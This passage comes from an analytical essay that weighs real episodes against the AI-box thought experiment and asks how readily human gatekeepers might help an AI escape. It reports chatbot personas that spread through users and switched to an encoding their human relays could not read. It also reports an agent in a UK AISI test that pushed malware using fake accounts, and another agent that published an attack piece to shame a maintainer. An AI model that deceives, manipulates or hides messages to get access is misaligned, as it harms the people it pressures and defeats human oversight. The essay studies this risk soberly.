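Lopez described people who went further and worked on a chatbot's behalf. Lopez looked through hundreds, perhaps thousands, of accounts, mostly on Reddit, without using AI for the research. A user, usually of GPT-4o, announced that the chatbot had "awakened" as a persona, a character with its own name and interests. The user then posted the persona's manifestos and appeals for AI rights, along with prompts meant to call up similar characters in other people's chatbots. Some accounts ended up posting almost nothing written by a human. This pattern hardly existed before January 2025 but spread quickly from April. Lopez called the characters Spiral Personas because many of the texts dwelt on spirals.

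These users did control something the AI needed, because a chatbot in an ordinary chat window can't post on Reddit and a person has to copy its words and paste them elsewhere. This wouldn't count as a release in Yudkowsky's game, but a real AI could do a lot with enough such helpers. According to Lopez, users often moved a persona to another company's model, and often at the chatbot's suggestion. In one exchange between two personas, the messages switched to an encoding, and Lopez presumed that the people passing them on no longer knew what they contained, which would leave them unable to act as gatekeepers.

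Lopez thought the personas were probably parasitic without being malicious. On this view, a persona that gets its user to spread it will become more common, as a virus does, even if neither the user nor the model plans it. Lopez also took seriously the possibility that the personas sincerely want company and rights, or that some are preparing for a takeover.

One critic objected to the word "parasite", arguing that people who help a chatbot because they believe it is a sentient being in trouble are acting out of misguided altruism, not infected. The critic said that ignoring this belief was as unhelpful as describing Christianity without mentioning what Christians believe. Lopez replied that a parasite is still a parasite even if its host feels happy and generous, and that the chatbots had encouraged an inflated sense of importance in these users. The disagreement matters for an AI box because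 better information about what the AI is would help gatekeepers more if they give in because of their beliefs than if they give in because the conversation itself is rewarding. *Persona Parasitology*, a later post, called the language of parasitism fairly descriptive so far and asked what it predicts.

Lopez's method can't show how common these cases are, since the search found only people who had posted in public and missed those who had similar conversations but didn't post about them. Lopez thought the strongest predictors were heavy use of cannabis or psychedelics, mental illness or brain injury, and an interest in mysticism, but these are impressions because there was no comparison group. Lopez also found only a few transcripts, so it's usually unclear whether the user or the chatbot first suggested the idea of an awakening. About half of the prompts Lopez tried produced a persona of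 the right kind, which suggests that users often asked for the persona they got.

Many users recovered, most often because the chatbot told too blatant a lie. In the quiz experiment by Liu and colleagues, people also trusted Claude less after they noticed that its advice was bad.

### Maintainers who refused

The people who most resemble gatekeepers are the maintainers of open-source software. Anyone can read the code and propose changes, and a maintainer decides whether to accept them. If he approves a harmful change, it can reach everyone who uses the program.

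In July 2026 an AI agent pressured someone during a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that agents were trying to solve a cybersecurity challenge, with internet access and with the developers' protective filters switched off. In ten of the 122 runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. Nine of those ten were among the 43 runs that used Anthropic's model Mythos 5.

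In the most serious case, the agent proposed a malicious change to a real project and created false identities to press the maintainer to approve it. Its task did not require this, and nobody had told it to deceive anyone. A student, Sinan Can Demir, noticed the malicious code and posted a warning. NDTV's *AI Agent Lied To A Student*, which carried a Reuters report, describes how two accounts, both run by the agent, then insisted that he was wrong. Constantin (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers*, quotes one of the agent's messages: "I don't think your warning is fair".

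SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026) reported that Demir began to doubt his conclusion. He ran the code in an isolated environment and confirmed that it was malicious, with help from Claude, another Anthropic model. The maintainer then closed the request for security reasons. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* also reported the rejection and said that AISI had found no evidence of harm to anyone.

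Here an AI was trying to get something that a person controlled, and it kept up the pressure by lying. But the maintainer and Demir faced a different problem from a gatekeeper's. Demir told Reuters that he thought he was dealing with a human. If the maintainer had approved the code, he would have been tricked into it, which isn't the same as releasing an AI. The agent was also trying to solve its challenge, not to get free, and AISI could not be certain when the agent understood that the people were real. AISI published a further report on 23 October, and Anthropic called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty", according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026).

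AISI credits the maintainer with catching the code, but Demir gave his warning before the maintainer closed the request. It is unknown what the maintainer would have done if only the agent's accounts had advised him. Demir's doubts suggest that a false majority can have some effect even on someone who is right. Demir settled the matter with a test that the agent couldn't fake, and no gatekeeper in a box game can do that.

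In February 2026, a maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing graphs, dealt with an agent he knew was an AI. He describes what happened in The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026). His project required a human who understood any new code to take part in submitting it, so when the agent proposed a change, he routinely closed the request. The agent then published an article attacking his character, which he took as an attempt to shame him into accepting the code. His position was harder than that of Yudkowsky's gatekeepers in that the AI player in a box game may not harm the gatekeeper's real reputation, but much easier in that he could refuse without listening to any arguments. The agent's operator later came forward, and a person may have shaped some of its behaviour.

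Constantin (2026) reported in *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal* that agents also reached outside systems in 2026 without needing anyone's consent.

### What loyalty is worth to a boxed AI

The table applies the four questions to all of these episodes.

| Episode | Had resolved to refuse? | Controlled something the AI asked for? | Was the system steering towards it? | Others exposed and not moved |
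|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lemoine and LaMDA | Apparently not | An introduction to a lawyer | It asked, but there is no sign of a plan | Google's reviewers and probably most of his group |
| Engineer in love with a chatbot | No | No | It pleaded for freedom, after a prompt that invited this | Unknown |
| Campaign for GPT-4o | No | Only through pressure on OpenAI | No good evidence | Unknown, presumably most users |
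| Users in mental-health crises | No | Not in general | Not towards release | Over 99% of weekly users show none of the signs |
| Users spreading a persona's messages | No | Their accounts and websites | Disputed | Unknown |
| matplotlib maintainer | Yes, by policy | Yes | Yes | He refused |
| Maintainer in the AISI test | Only to reject harmful code | Yes | Yes, under false names | He refused |

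One reading of these episodes is that ordinary systems already win loyalty without trying, so a system that tried would do far better. Lemoine and the engineer knew how language models work, and both became attached to systems with no evident aim of getting out. "Without trying" may be too strong, though, because developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings, which tends to reward whatever pleases users. OpenAI treated GPT-4o's sycophancy as a fault to correct. Even so, pleasing users is very different from planning an escape.

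The loyalty is also rare, as far as anyone has measured. If 0.15% of users show heightened attachment in a given week, a randomly chosen gatekeeper has about a one in 670 chance of being among them. A company with 5,000 employees who use the system would have seven or eight such users on average, so an AI that could talk to all of them would probably find an ally. But weekly attachment among casual users may be a poor predictor of how attached someone becomes when their job is to talk to one AI all day.

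Almost none of these people were gatekeepers, and the clearest gatekeepers, the two maintainers, refused. But two refusals are very little evidence about how often such people would give in. By the calculation used for Clinton's record without escapes, they are compatible with a chance of yielding as high as 78%. Both maintainers also had protection that Yudkowsky's gatekeepers lacked. One had a policy that made refusal routine, and the other had a stranger who had tested the code. AISI wrote that in several cases "the margin between failure and success was narrow" and depended on human vigilance, with no technical barrier that would reliably stop a more capable agent.

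In these episodes, the people who loved a chatbot could usually give it very little, and the maintainers, who could have given the agents what they requested, had no affection for them. A much better test would involve someone who has talked to a system every day for months and can also grant the access it requests. Lemoine, who acted on LaMDA's requests, came closest to this.
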